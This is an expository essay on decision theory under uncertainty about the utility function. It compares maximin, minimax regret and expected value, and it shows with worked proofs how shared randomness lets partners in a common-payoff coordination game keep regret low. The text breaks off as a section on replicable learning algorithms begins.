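# Worst-case and expected-value choice under an unknown utility function: pessimism about utilities and pessimism about shared randomness

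## What can a cautious decision-maker be pessimistic about?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. In its standard form, expected utility theory, the decision-maker knows their utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is) and is uncertain only about the facts. Sometimes the utility function is uncertain too. A guardian may not know what a child will come to value, and a person torn between the army and the priesthood may not know which career is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some philosophers treat such cases as ordinary uncertainty. In their view, there is a fact about how the careers compare, and a chooser who cannot discover it should put probabilities on the possible answers.

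A decision-maker who doesn't know the utility function can average over the candidates or guard against the worst of them. If the choice may also depend on a random event, such as a coin toss, the decision-maker can likewise average over the possible outcomes or guard against the worst one.

### Two options and a coin

The smallest case has one person, two options (A and B), and two candidate utility functions. u_A gives A the value 1 and B the value 0, and u_B reverses these values. Whichever option the person takes, the worst-case utility is 0. Now suppose the person tosses a fair coin and takes A on heads and B on tails.

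| True utility function | Take A | Take B | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Coin, averaged over the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| u_B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Two people can both be pessimistic about the utility function, know the coin's odds exactly, and differ only in how they treat the coin. One averages over the toss, reads the last column, and finds that the coin raises the worst case from 0 to 1/2. The other also assumes that the coin falls badly, reads the two columns before that, and finds a worst case of 0, so the coin is useless to them.

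Pessimism about known odds looks strange in ordinary gambling. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $5 on tails. Someone who assumes the worst turns it down to avoid losing $5, even though the bet is worth $2.50 on average.

Howard Raiffa proposed the hedge in the table in 1961, in a comment on Daniel Ellsberg's experiments with urns of unknown contents. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) later offered it to students in the experiment reported in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls. Another held 100 green and yellow balls in proportions the students did not know. The students could bet on white, green or yellow, or let a coin choose between green and yellow, and a winning bet paid $10.

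Some students first watched a video explaining the bet ball by ball, which showed that the coin wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. Others watched a video explaining the same bet toss by toss, in which heads gives you a bet on green and tails a bet on yellow, each with an unknown chance of winning. Both descriptions are true. Of the students who watched only the ball-by-ball video, 67% (32 of 48) chose the coin, compared with 41% (18 of 44) of those who watched only the toss-by-toss video and 26% (14 of 54) of those who watched no video. These groups are small, and the students were unsure about a colour, not about what was good for them. Still, their choices varied with the description they saw, and the two descriptions differ in whether they average across a row of the table or treat each side of the coin separately.

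### Terms

Expected utility is the average of the utilities that might result, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. If utility is measured in dollars, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 40 + 90 = 180.

A prior is a probability distribution over the candidate utility functions before any observation. For example, a prior of 0.7 on u_A and 0.3 on u_B makes A worth 0.7 and B worth 0.3. A policy specifies an action for each possible observation. One policy is to take the umbrella if the sky is dark and otherwise leave it.

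Maximin means choosing the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest. Among the three policies in the table (A, B and the coin), a person who averages over the toss and applies maximin picks the coin. Regret is the best utility one could have attained by knowing the true utility function, minus the utility one gets, so taking B when u_A is true brings a regret of 1. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This is again the coin, whose largest regret is 1/2. The two rules agree in this example because the best attainable utility is 1 under both functions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined (2026)* warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two lead to the same choice only in special cases.

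Much of this vocabulary comes from statistical decision theory, where the unknown is a "state of nature" such as the true effect of a drug. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, writes welfare as w(c, s), a number that depends on the action c and the state s. For a fixed s, w ranks the actions, so each possible state corresponds to one candidate utility function. In one part of its analysis, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space (2026)* makes this step explicit by looking for the largest regret over a space of feasible welfare functions.

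When more than one person is involved, randomness can be private or shared. *Structure in Communication Complexity and Constant-Cost Complexity Classes (2024)* gives the usual definitions for two players, Alice and Bob. With private randomness they have separate, independent random strings, and with shared randomness they both receive the same string. If Alice and Bob each toss a coin in different rooms, they will match half the time, but if they watch the same coin on a screen, they can match every time. Shared randomness can also replace private randomness, since Alice and Bob can divide a long shared string and each use a separate part. The distinction doesn't matter for a person acting alone, so the table didn't need to include it.

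### The coordination game

Jessica Taylor, posting under the name jessicata (2018), in *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, described a game in which the distinction matters a great deal. (The title refers to the donkey of the fable that starves between two equally good piles of hay.) Two partners each choose X or Y at the same moment, and both receive the same utility:

| | Partner 2 chooses X | Partner 2 chooses Y |
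|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 chooses X | 1 | 0 |
| Partner 1 chooses Y | 0 | u |

Each value of u between 0 and 2 corresponds to one candidate utility function, and neither partner sees the true value. Each partner independently gets an observation drawn uniformly from between u − ε and u + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The partners can agree on policies beforehand but cannot talk once they have their observations. In one version of the game, they also both see a random number R, which is uniform between 0 and 1 and does not depend on u.

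Without noise, the partners could both choose X if u is below 1 and Y otherwise. With noise, the natural adaptation is for each to choose X if their own observation is below 1 and Y otherwise. Take ε = 0.1. If u is 1.3, both observations lie between 1.2 and 1.4, so both partners choose Y and each gets 1.3. If u is exactly 1, each observation has an even chance of falling below 1, independently of the other, so the partners mismatch half the time. Their expected utility is then 1/2, although they would each get 1 if both chose X or both chose Y. More precise observations (a smaller ε) narrow the range of u in which the partners can mismatch, but at u = 1 they still mismatch half the time.

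Taylor proves that partners who choose independently will do badly at some value of u whatever policy they use, and that partners who share R can come close to the best attainable utility at every value of u if the noise is small.

### The discussion of 2018

Taylor took the result to suggest that near-optimal play may require something like shared randomness, even among partners who want the same thing. The LessWrong user gjm replied that R matters because the partners share it and an adversary cannot see it, and that this has little to do with randomness as such. The adversary here is a real or imagined opponent who picks the utility function to hurt the policy.

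If nobody is picking u to hurt the partners, gjm argued, they should care about something like an average over u, and they do not need R. If they are so cautious that they consider the worst case in everything, they should also consider the worst value of R, and then R does not help them. That leaves partners who face an adversary with no control over R, and partners who care about "pessimizing" over u "but not w.r.t. R". Taylor replied that this seemed "basically right", and added that there are reasons to care about the worst case besides literal adversaries. For example, her post mentions that the environment may be so hard to model that the partners cannot find a policy that rarely leads to near-ties.

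The user Dagon doubted that the draw did anything, since the partners would have done exactly as well by agreeing in advance on whatever value R takes. Dagon asked why they shouldn't just settle on R = 0.5 and skip the draw. Taylor answered that some value of u would then give them a bad expected utility. Dagon replied that the same is true of every other value of R.

Both were right, as the table of the two options shows. For each side of the coin, there is a utility function under which the person gets 0, but for every utility function, the average over the two sides is 1/2. Rohin Shah, another commenter, said the dispute arose because the theorems concern every value of u. Proving such a claim in effect means letting an adversary choose u, so it matters whether the adversary chooses before or after the draw. He also pointed out that the post gives no probability distribution for u, so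 one cannot average over u.

Computer scientists make the same distinction when they ask whether an opponent can see a random string. Hadad and Naor (2025), in *Shared Randomness in Locally Checkable Problems*, sketch a grid of processors in which the processors of at least one row must all output the bit that the rightmost processor in that row received. There is not enough time for that bit to reach the whole row. If each row has a shared random bit, its processors can all output that bit, and they are right with probability 1/2. With ten rows, the probability that every row fails is 1/1024. This calculation assumes that whoever sets the inputs does not know the random string. An adversary who has seen it can give every rightmost processor the opposite of its row's shared bit, so that every row fails. Hadad and Naor take this possibility seriously because the string cannot always be kept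 secret until the inputs are fixed, and if the same string is used for several computations in succession, the results of one can affect the inputs of the next.

### Names for the criteria

*Expected value* is the criterion of someone who has a prior and averages over both the utility functions and R.

*Worst utility, average draw* pessimises over the utility functions only, meaning that it judges a policy by the utility function that is worst for it. It calculates the policy's expected utility over R under each utility function and takes the lowest figure. In the table the coin scores 1/2. That score applies ex ante, before the draw is known. Ex post, once the coin has landed heads, the person holds A and the worst case is 0 again. Combining a worst-case state with an averaged draw is normal practice in statistical decision theory. Abraham Wald, who founded the subject, measured a policy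 in each state by its expected result over random samples, and maximin then takes the state in which that expectation is lowest. Manski includes among the samples a uniform random number between 0 and 1 that carries no information about the true state, which is what R is in the coordination game.

*Worst utility, worst draw* takes the worst case over both the utility functions and R, and gives the coin a score of 0. In the coordination game, both pessimistic criteria still average over the noise in the partners' observations.

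An adversary who sees R before choosing the utility function fits neither "worst utility, worst draw" nor "worst utility, average draw" exactly. This adversary picks the worst utility function for each draw, but the draw may still be lucky, so Hadad and Naor still count successes over all possible strings. In general, a policy does at least as well by this standard as by the first, and no better than by the second. In the coin example, averaging over draws makes no difference, because one of the two utility functions gives 0 whichever side lands.

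## Is the worst case the lowest utility or the largest regret?

A person who wants to guard against the worst utility function has to decide whether that is the one under which a policy has the lowest utility, as in maximin, or the largest regret, as in minimax regret. Both rules select the coin in the two-option example, but they give different results in the coordination game.

### Always choosing X

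In the coordination game, u is what the partners get if both choose Y. If both always choose X, they get 1 whatever u is. No policy can guarantee more, because at u = 0 the best possible payoff is 1. Always choosing X is therefore optimal under maximin, and the partners can do it without using their observations or a random number.

Maximin also rules out cautious attempts to improve on this policy. Suppose the partners choose Y only when they observe a number above 1.9. If u is 1.9, each observation exceeds 1.9 half the time. Both partners choose X with probability 1/4 and both choose Y with probability 1/4, so their expected utility is 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.725. With small noise, the threshold policy would give them 2 at u = 2, but that doesn't affect how maximin ranks it.

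Measuring the worst case by regret gives a different result. At u = 2, partners who always choose X get 1 when they could have had 2, so their regret is 1. The table compares this policy with two others, assuming small noise.

| Policy | Lowest expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose X | 1 | 1 (at u = 2) |
| Always choose Y | 0 | 1 (at u = 0) |
| Choose X if one's own observation is below 1, otherwise Y | about 1/2 | about 1/2 (near u = 1) |

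Maximin ranks always choosing X above the policy that uses the observations, and minimax regret ranks them the other way round.

Taylor states her theorems in terms of regret, the shortfall from the best attainable utility, which is max(1, u), the larger of 1 and u. She proves that partners who choose independently cannot guarantee more than max(1, u) − 1/2 at every value of u. At u = 2 this expression equals 1.5, while always choosing X yields only 1.

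A reply under Taylor's post describes the guarantee more loosely, as an expected utility that is "pretty good" regardless of u, and says that partners cannot attain it without shared randomness. This is true if "pretty good" means close to the best attainable utility, but it would be false if the phrase meant a high minimum, since always choosing X guarantees 1.

### Wald's rule and Savage's reading of it

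Both criteria come from Wald's statistical decision theory. Wald recommended minimising the largest possible loss, and by loss he meant negative income. His rule therefore maximises the lowest possible income, which is maximin. The statistician Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and took the loss to be regret, which turns Wald's rule into minimax regret.

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) explains how the two readings arose. Wald considered a problem typical if the best attainable income is zero in every state. For example, a correct decision might cost nothing and a wrong one might cost 5. Regret then equals negative income, so Savage assumed that Wald had regret in mind. Wald told him that he hadn't, but was tentatively sympathetic to the regret version. Savage himself preferred the word "loss", because "regret" sounded emotional and suggested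 that people always find out what they missed. The coordination game isn't typical in Wald's sense, because the best attainable utility varies from 1 to 2.

Wald offered little justification for his rule beyond saying that it might appeal to some people. Savage defended the regret version only when the minimax regret is small compared with what other choices put at risk. Someone who follows the rule can then tell a critic that they will lose at most this small amount, and the critic cannot promise the same for their own alternative. Savage thought such cases were common because observations are often cheap compared with what depends on the decision. Manski's *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (2019) describes the minimax-regret choice as "uniformly nearest to optimal".

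### Objections to maximin

The main objection to maximin is that it evaluates each policy only under the utility function where that policy does worst. Savage illustrates this with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder has a utility of −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it has a utility of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. The ladder's two possible conditions act as two candidate utility functions over the same two options.

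Without a test, a person using maximin replaces the ladder, which is reasonable. Now suppose a free test always passes a sound ladder and passes a defective one only once in 100 times. If the person follows the test and the ladder is defective, their expected utility is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. This is slightly below the −1 from always replacing the ladder, so under maximin they still replace it, even after it has passed. Following the test has a largest regret of 0.09, while always replacing the ladder has a regret of 2 if it is sound, so following the test is the better choice of the two under minimax regret.

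Savage also reports an example by Hodges and Lehmann in which the maximin choice stays the same no matter how many observations are made. A person watches n tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, p, is unknown, and then names a number x between 0 and 1 to predict the next toss. The fine is (1 − x)² if the coin lands heads and x² if it lands tails. Naming 1/2 brings a fine of 1/4 either way. If the coin is fair, every other number brings an average fine above 1/4, so the maximin choice is 1/2 even after 100 heads in 100 tosses. The regret from naming x is (x − p)². After 100 tosses, the minimax-regret prediction has an expected regret of 1/484 whatever p is, whereas always naming 1/2 can bring a regret of 1/4.

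The axiomatic argument for maximin depends on which payoffs are possible. John Milnor published axioms for maximin in 1954, and Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that they single it out if the payoffs achievable in different states overlap. If some states always pay less than all the others, one can ignore those bad states without violating the axioms. Suppose option A is worth 1 under one utility function and 10 under another, and option B is worth 0 and 100. Maximin chooses A, which is better by 1 under the first function but worse by 90 under the second. The payoffs under the two functions don't overlap, so the axioms don't require this choice. Puppe and Schlag found that the axioms for minimax regret depend on overlap in a similar way.

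### Objections to minimax regret

Minimax regret also evaluates each policy under a single utility function, the one that gives it the largest regret. In the coin-prediction problem, the minimax-regret prediction is the observed proportion of heads, moved slightly towards 1/2. Savage compares this with predicting the observed proportion itself. After about 100,000 tosses, the unadjusted proportion has the larger expected regret only if p, the probability of heads, is within about 0.04 of 1/2, and even there the difference is less than 1%. For other values of p its expected regret is smaller, and if p is 1 it has none, yet minimax regret still ranks it lower. Savage concluded that minimax regret is at best a rule of thumb.

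Neither criterion takes into account how plausible the utility functions are. In 1954 Savage imagined an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone following maximin would not bet on either side, because betting could lose money. Under minimax regret, they would flip a fair coin to decide whether to bet, because betting and not betting could be equally large mistakes. Savage expected his readers to consider a bet against obsolescence a very sound investment.

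Savage also described a manufacturer of paper napkins who doesn't know how much the public cares about quality. He wrote that strict use of the minimax rule would take the manufacturer out of the napkin business. He thought that in practice people often have to rely on probabilities for the state of the public, and that they were increasingly using minimax methods for the state of the product. The manufacturer can therefore combine the two methods, averaging over the possible states of the public while guarding against the worst state of the product.

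An objection specific to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the options already there. In *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance*, students have to find numbers that make this happen. The following numbers do so, for a person who has to pick one option outright:

| Option | Utility under u₁ | Utility under u₂ | Largest regret if only A and B are available | Largest regret if C is also available |
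|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 5 | – | 8 |

When only A and B are available, the person takes A. When C is added, they switch to B, even though A and B haven't changed. They switch because C raises the best attainable utility under u₂ from 3 to 5, which increases A's largest regret, while B's largest regret comes from u₁ and stays at 4.

The effect remains even if the person can randomise. With two options they choose B with probability 3/7, and with three they choose B with probability 5/7 and never choose C. The example violates Chernoff's condition, under which someone willing to choose an option from a longer list should also be willing to choose it from a shorter list that contains it.

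Savage agreed that this behaviour would be absurd in a rule meant to pick the best option, like telling a butcher that, since there is goose, you'll have duck instead of chicken. But he didn't think the rule was meant to do that, and he found the behaviour natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. If the candidate utility functions are like committee members with conflicting wishes, a new option can change the regret under each of them.

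Maximin avoids this problem because an option's lowest utility doesn't depend on what else is available. But it has a different defect, which Savage thought made its ranking absurd. Suppose one option is worth 0 under u₁ and 10 under u₂, and another is worth 0 under u₁ and 1 under u₂. Maximin ranks them equally, although the first is never worse and may be much better. Someone who uses maximin can avoid such ties by first discarding any option if another is at least as good under every utility function and better under at least one.

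### The scale of each utility function

The choice between the criteria also depends on whether the utility functions share a scale. In the two-option coin example, multiplying u_B (the function that ranks B higher) by 10 leaves its ranking of the options unchanged but changes the recommendation of every criterion. Adding 5 to u_B changes only the maximin recommendation. The table assumes the person averages over any random draw.

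| Change to u_B | Maximin | Minimax regret | Even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A with probability 1/2 | A with probability 1/2 | indifferent |
| Multiply by 10 | A with probability 10/11 | B with probability 10/11 | B for certain |
| Add 5 | A for certain | A with probability 1/2 | indifferent |

Let p be the probability of choosing A after u_B is multiplied by 10. The expected utility is p under u_A and 10(1 − p) under u_B. Maximin maximizes the lower of the two, which happens when they are equal, at p = 10/11. A small chance of B is enough to raise the expected utility under u_B to the same level as under u_A, so maximin assigns most of the probability to A.

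Under minimax regret, choosing B when u_A is true has a regret of 1, and choosing A when u_B is true has a regret of 10. If p is the probability of choosing A, the expected regret is 1 − p under u_A and 10p under u_B. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/11. Most of the probability goes to B because wrongly choosing A has ten times the regret. In Manski's general formula for two options, the probability of choosing an option is its largest possible advantage divided by the sum of both options' largest possible advantages. For B this is 10/(10 + 1). Someone with an even prior values A at 1/2 and B at 5, so they have no reason to mix them.

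The gap widens as the multiplier grows. If it is 1,000, maximin chooses A with probability 1,000/1,001, and minimax regret chooses B with the same probability. A utility function with very large stakes therefore barely affects the choice under maximin but almost entirely determines it under minimax regret.

Adding a constant to u_B changes the utility of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't affect regret. Savage makes the same point with a guessing game in which players pay a tax of 10 or receive a bonus of 20, depending on the true state. Their guesses can't change the tax or the bonus, so neither affects their regret.

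One way to get a common scale is to set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 under every utility function. In the coin example, this cancels the factor of 10 and makes the coin the right choice again under both pessimistic criteria. Savage recalls John von Neumann stressing that if a venture can only succeed or fail, one can set failure to 0 and success to 1 without loss of generality. That is true for a single utility function, but giving several the same range amounts to assuming that the stakes are equally high under each.

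That assumption can discard important information. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* criticises using standard statistical tests to choose medical treatments. Such tests usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, however much patients would lose from either mistake. Minimax regret takes the size of those losses into account. If a factor of 10 means that one mistake would harm patients ten times as much as another, a doctor shouldn't remove that difference by normalising.

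Normalising by range can also bring back the problem of added options. If the best and worst outcomes come from the available options, a new option can change the scale. If they come from every conceivable outcome, someone has to decide what counts as conceivable. Giving the functions equal variance across the options instead makes each function's scale depend on all of its values, not just the two extremes, but a new option can still change the scale.

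A third option is to measure regret as a fraction of the best attainable utility. In the coordination game, partners who always choose X lose at most half of it, which happens at u = 2. The policy that uses the observations loses about half near u = 1, so it no longer has the clear advantage it had under ordinary regret. Taylor's measure of regret is the right one only if the game's payoffs are on a common scale.

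### Asking questions to reduce regret

Sometimes the decision-maker can learn more about the utility function by asking the person whose utility it is. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Craig Boutilier and colleagues, 2006) applies minimax regret to systems that must recommend a product while knowing the user's preferences only roughly. An option's largest regret is the most by which any other option could beat it under any utility function consistent with the user's answers so far. The system recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest.

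One of their methods for choosing questions starts with the recommended option and the rival against which its regret is largest. It then asks about an uncertain utility value that affects one of these two, and can leave values that affect only other options for later.

A made-up example shows how the procedure lets an adviser ask fewer questions. A buyer is choosing between three homes. The large home scores 10 for size and 0 for location, the central home scores 0 for size and 10 for location, and the middling home scores 6 for both. The buyer's utility is a weighted average of the two scores. The adviser doesn't know w, the weight on size, which may be anything from 0 to 1.

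| What the adviser knows | Largest regret: large | Largest regret: central | Largest regret: middling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about w | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| The buyer prefers the large home to the central one (w above 1/2) | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| The buyer also prefers the large home to the middling one (w above 0.6) | 0 | 10 | 4 |

At first the adviser recommends the middling home, because it can fall short by at most 4. After one answer the adviser recommends the large home instead, whose largest regret is 1. If the buyer can accept that, the adviser can stop. Otherwise the adviser asks the buyer to compare the large home with the middling one, now the strongest alternative, and the answer determines which home is best. If the buyer prefers the middling home, w lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and the middling home is the best choice. Two questions are enough whatever w is, even though they may narrow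 w only to between 0.6 and 1.

After the first answer, the large home is sure to be worth at least 5, but the middling home is worth 6 whatever w is. An adviser who follows maximin therefore still recommends the middling home, even though the buyer could lose as much as 4 by taking it and at most 1 by taking the large one.

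## Why do partners need shared randomness to do well under every utility function?

In the coordination game, partners who choose independently have a regret of at least 1/2 at some value of u, however small the noise is. Taylor proves that if they share the random number R, they can keep their regret to at most 2√ε + ε, which approaches 0 as the noise shrinks.

### Choosing independently

Partner 1's policy gives a probability of choosing Y for each observation. This probability can be 0 or 1, or something in between if partner 1 tosses private coins. Partner 1's overall chance of choosing Y at u, written τ(u), is the average of these probabilities over all observations between u − ε and u + ε.

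The proof depends on τ having no jumps. If u rises by a small amount s, the range of possible observations loses a strip of width s at the bottom and gains one at the top. Each strip makes up s/(2ε) of the range, so τ changes by at most s/(2ε). With ε = 0.1, for example, raising u by 0.01 changes τ by at most 0.05. Even if Partner 1 switches abruptly from X to Y at some observation, τ changes gradually because the observations are noisy.

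There are three cases:

- **τ(0) is at least 1/2.** At u = 0 the partners get something only if both choose X, and partner 1 does so at most half the time. Their expected utility is at most 1/2, and they could have had 1.
- **τ(2) is at most 1/2.** At u = 2 partner 1 chooses X at least half the time, and the partners then get at most 1. The rest of the time they get at most 2. Their expected utility is at most 1.5, and they could have had 2.
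- **τ(0) is below 1/2 and τ(2) is above 1/2.** Since τ has no jumps, it equals exactly 1/2 at some value of u in between. At that value partner 1 is equally likely to choose X and Y. Partner 2's noise and coins are independent of partner 1's, so the partners match half the time whatever partner 2 does. A match pays at most max(1, u), so they lose at least half of the best attainable utility, which is at least 1/2.

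So in every case, the regret is at least 1/2 for some u. The argument uses only partner 1's policy, so the bound would hold even if partner 2 saw u exactly. Taylor points out that seeing u exactly wouldn't help the partners if their chances of choosing Y changed continuously with u.

A fixed threshold at 1 comes very close to this bound. The partners' largest regret is about 0.503 for ε = 0.1, at a value of u just above 1, and about 0.50003 for ε = 0.01. Without shared randomness, no other pair of policies could lower these figures by more than about 0.003 and 0.00003, respectively.

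The computer scientist Leslie Lamport used a similar continuity argument for what he called Buridan's principle, which states that no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. For example, a circuit that detects which of two signals arrived first may take arbitrarily long to settle if they arrive at almost the same time. In the coordination game, both partners always decide in time but may choose differently.

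### A shared threshold

With R, the partners can use a threshold that changes from one draw to the next but is always the same for both of them. They set

T = 1 − √ε + 2√ε × R

and each chooses Y if their own observation is above T. Since R is uniform between 0 and 1, T is uniform between 1 − √ε and 1 + √ε. With ε = 0.01, T lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If u is 1 and R is 0.3, T is 0.96. Both observations are at least 0.99, so both partners choose Y.

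They mismatch only if T falls between their observations, which are at most 2ε apart. T is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width 2√ε, so the chance of a mismatch is at most 2ε/(2√ε) = √ε. This holds for every u, as long as u does not depend on R. The regret then depends on where u lies:

- **u is at least √ε + ε away from 1.** Both observations lie on the same side of every possible threshold. The partners always match on the better option and have no regret.
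- **u is at least 1 but less than 1 + √ε + ε.** A match pays at least 1, so the expected utility is at least 1 − √ε. The best attainable utility is u, so the regret is less than 2√ε + ε.
- **u is below 1 but above 1 − √ε − ε.** A match pays at least u, so the expected utility is at least (1 − √ε)(1 − √ε − ε), which is more than 1 − 2√ε. The best attainable utility is 1, so the regret is less than 2√ε.

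Taylor's proof doesn't separate the last two cases, and it assumes that every match is worth at least 1. That assumption is false when both partners choose Y and u is below 1, but her bound still holds.

For ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.21, and for ε = 0.0001 it is 0.0201. It improves on the 1/2 for independent choices only if ε is below about 0.05. The actual regret is much lower than the bound. For ε = 0.01 the largest regret is about 0.047, at about u = 1.05, where the partners mismatch about 3% of the time and both choose X a little under a quarter of the time. For ε = 0.0001 the largest regret is about 0.0046.

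The square root comes from a trade-off in how widely the threshold T varies. For any single draw of T, the partners still often mismatch when u falls in a narrow band about as wide as the noise. Drawing T at random moves this band, so any given u is rarely inside it. If T ranges from 1 − h to 1 + h, the chance of a mismatch is at most ε/h, so a wider range means fewer mismatches. But a wider range also makes the partners agree on the worse option more often, which can lower their utility by up to about h. The two limits are equal when h = √ε.

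The same rule would work badly if each partner drew their own R. With ε = 0.01, each would choose Y with probability between 1/4 and 3/4 whenever u is between 0.95 and 1.05. They would then mismatch at least 3/8 of the time across that range, which is much wider than the range in which a fixed threshold causes trouble. If they share R, they choose Y on the same draws, even though each partner's chance of choosing Y is unchanged and still passes through 1/2 at u = 1.

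A commenter asked Taylor whether this was a correlated equilibrium, a game theory concept in which players follow a common random signal because none of them gains by ignoring it. She replied that the two were related but not the same. Partners who want the same thing and know u can take the better option without any signal. R is useful here because one pair of policies has to work for every u.

The partners don't have to see R perfectly. If each reads it with a small random error and their readings never differ by more than η, the chance of a mismatch rises to at most √ε + η. However, collecting more readings may not remove the remaining mismatches. Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe (2019), in *Communication for Generating Correlation*, report a theorem by Witsenhausen about two people whose observations are correlated but have nothing exactly in common. Without communicating, they cannot turn their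 observations into even one fair coin toss on which they are sure to agree.

### More players and more options

Taylor extends the method to any common-payoff game, which is a game where all players receive the same utility. The game has n players and m joint actions, each consisting of one choice per player. The coordination game, for example, has two players and four joint actions. Each player sees a table with the utility of every joint action, but each entry may be wrong by up to ε.

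Each player uses a softmax to turn their table into probabilities, so that a joint action with observed utility v has probability proportional to exp(cv). The number c controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best joint actions. The players agree in advance on an order for the joint actions. Each player then lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 in that order, finds the joint action whose segment contains R, and carries out their own part of it.

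For example, take three joint actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0, with c = 20. A player who sees these exact values gives the actions probabilities of about 0.881, 0.119 and 0. A player who sees 0.91 instead of 0.9 gives them probabilities of about 0.858, 0.142 and 0. The two players select different joint actions only if R falls between 0.858 and 0.881, which happens on 2.3% of draws.

The players can lose utility because the softmax sometimes selects an inferior joint action, which lowers their utility by at most m/(ec) on average, where e is about 2.718. They can also lose utility by selecting different joint actions, because their segments have different boundaries. Taylor shows that the noise moves each boundary by at most exp(2cε) − 1 from its position under the true utilities. Each of the n players has up to m boundaries, so the chance that at least one player departs from the joint action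 selected under the true utilities is at most nm(exp(2cε) − 1).

A larger c reduces the loss from inferior joint actions but makes mismatches more likely. Taylor picks a value of c that balances the two, and finds that the regret is at most

4m√(nεD/e),

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest utilities in the table. This also approaches 0 as the noise shrinks, but it is proportional to m. Ten players with two options each already have 1,024 joint actions.

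### Correlated sampling

Laying the probabilities end to end can cause many mismatches even when the players' probabilities are almost the same. With 1,000 joint actions, for example, one player might give each a probability of 0.001, while the other gives the first 500 a probability of 0.00101 and the last 500 a probability of 0.00099. The small differences add up along the line until, in the middle, the players' boundaries are five segments apart, and the players select different joint actions about 90% of the time.

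Total variation distance measures how different two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each outcome, and in this example it is only 0.005. The players could do much better with correlated sampling, in which two people use shared randomness to draw from different distributions and try to get the same result without communicating. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) describes a method by Thomas Holenstein whose chance of disagreement is at most 2d/(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes.

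One version of the method works like throwing darts at a board with one column for each joint action. Each player marks every column at a height equal to the probability they give that action. The shared randomness provides a series of darts that land uniformly across the board. Each player chooses the joint action whose column contains the first dart to land below their own mark. They select each joint action with the probability they gave it, because that dart is equally likely to land anywhere below their marks.

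Both players take the same column if the first dart to land below at least one of their marks lands below both. The areas below the higher mark in each column add up to 1 + d, and the areas below the lower mark add up to 1 − d, so this happens with probability (1 − d)/(1 + d). The players therefore disagree with probability at most 2d/(1 + d), which is about 1% with the 1,000 joint actions above.

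Sudan and colleagues note that a common random threshold works even better when there are only two outcomes, because the chance of disagreement is then d. In the coordination game, the outcomes are "both choose X" and "both choose Y", and d is at most √ε. For ε = 0.01, the common threshold therefore limits the chance of disagreement to 10%, while the dart method would allow 18%.

In a larger game, correlated sampling gives a bound on mismatches that does not depend on m. The noise changes each softmax probability by a factor of at most exp(2cε), so the distance between a player's distribution and the one based on the true utilities is at most 2cε. With the dart method, a given player selects a different joint action from the one selected by the true utilities with probability at most 4cε. The probability that at least one of the n players does so is at most 4ncε.

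The loss from inferior joint actions has a standard bound of ln(m)/c, which grows much more slowly with m than Taylor's m/(ec). Balancing the two losses as before gives a regret of at most 4√(nεD ln m). The table compares the bounds for two players with D = 1 and ε = 0.0001.

| Joint actions | Bound with segments laid end to end | Bound with correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
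| 100 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 0.15 |

Regret cannot exceed 1 here, so the bounds of 3.4 and 34 guarantee nothing.

Bavarian and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee less disagreement than 2d/(1 + d) for all pairs of distributions. In their proof, Alice and Bob each receive a random set that contains each of many elements with probability p, independently of the other's set. Each must name an element of their own set, and they try to name the same one.

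Whatever Bob does, Alice's best response is to name the element of her set that Bob is most likely to name. This amounts to ranking all the elements and naming the highest one she has, and Bob's best response is to use the same ranking. They both name the top element with probability p², and both name the second with probability (1 − p)²p², because both must have the second element and lack the first. Summed over all ranks, the probability that they agree is at most p/(2 − p). For p = 0.9, they disagree at least 18% of the time. The distance d between the uniform distributions over their two sets is then about 0.1, so 2d/(1 + d) is also about 18%. Shared randomness cannot help them here, because it would only let them switch between strategies that are no better than this one.

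### Replicable algorithms

A similar problem arises in machine learning. A learning algorithm takes a sample of data and returns an answer, such as a rule for recognising spam. Two research groups that run the same algorithm on different samples often get different answers, even if both samples come from the same source.

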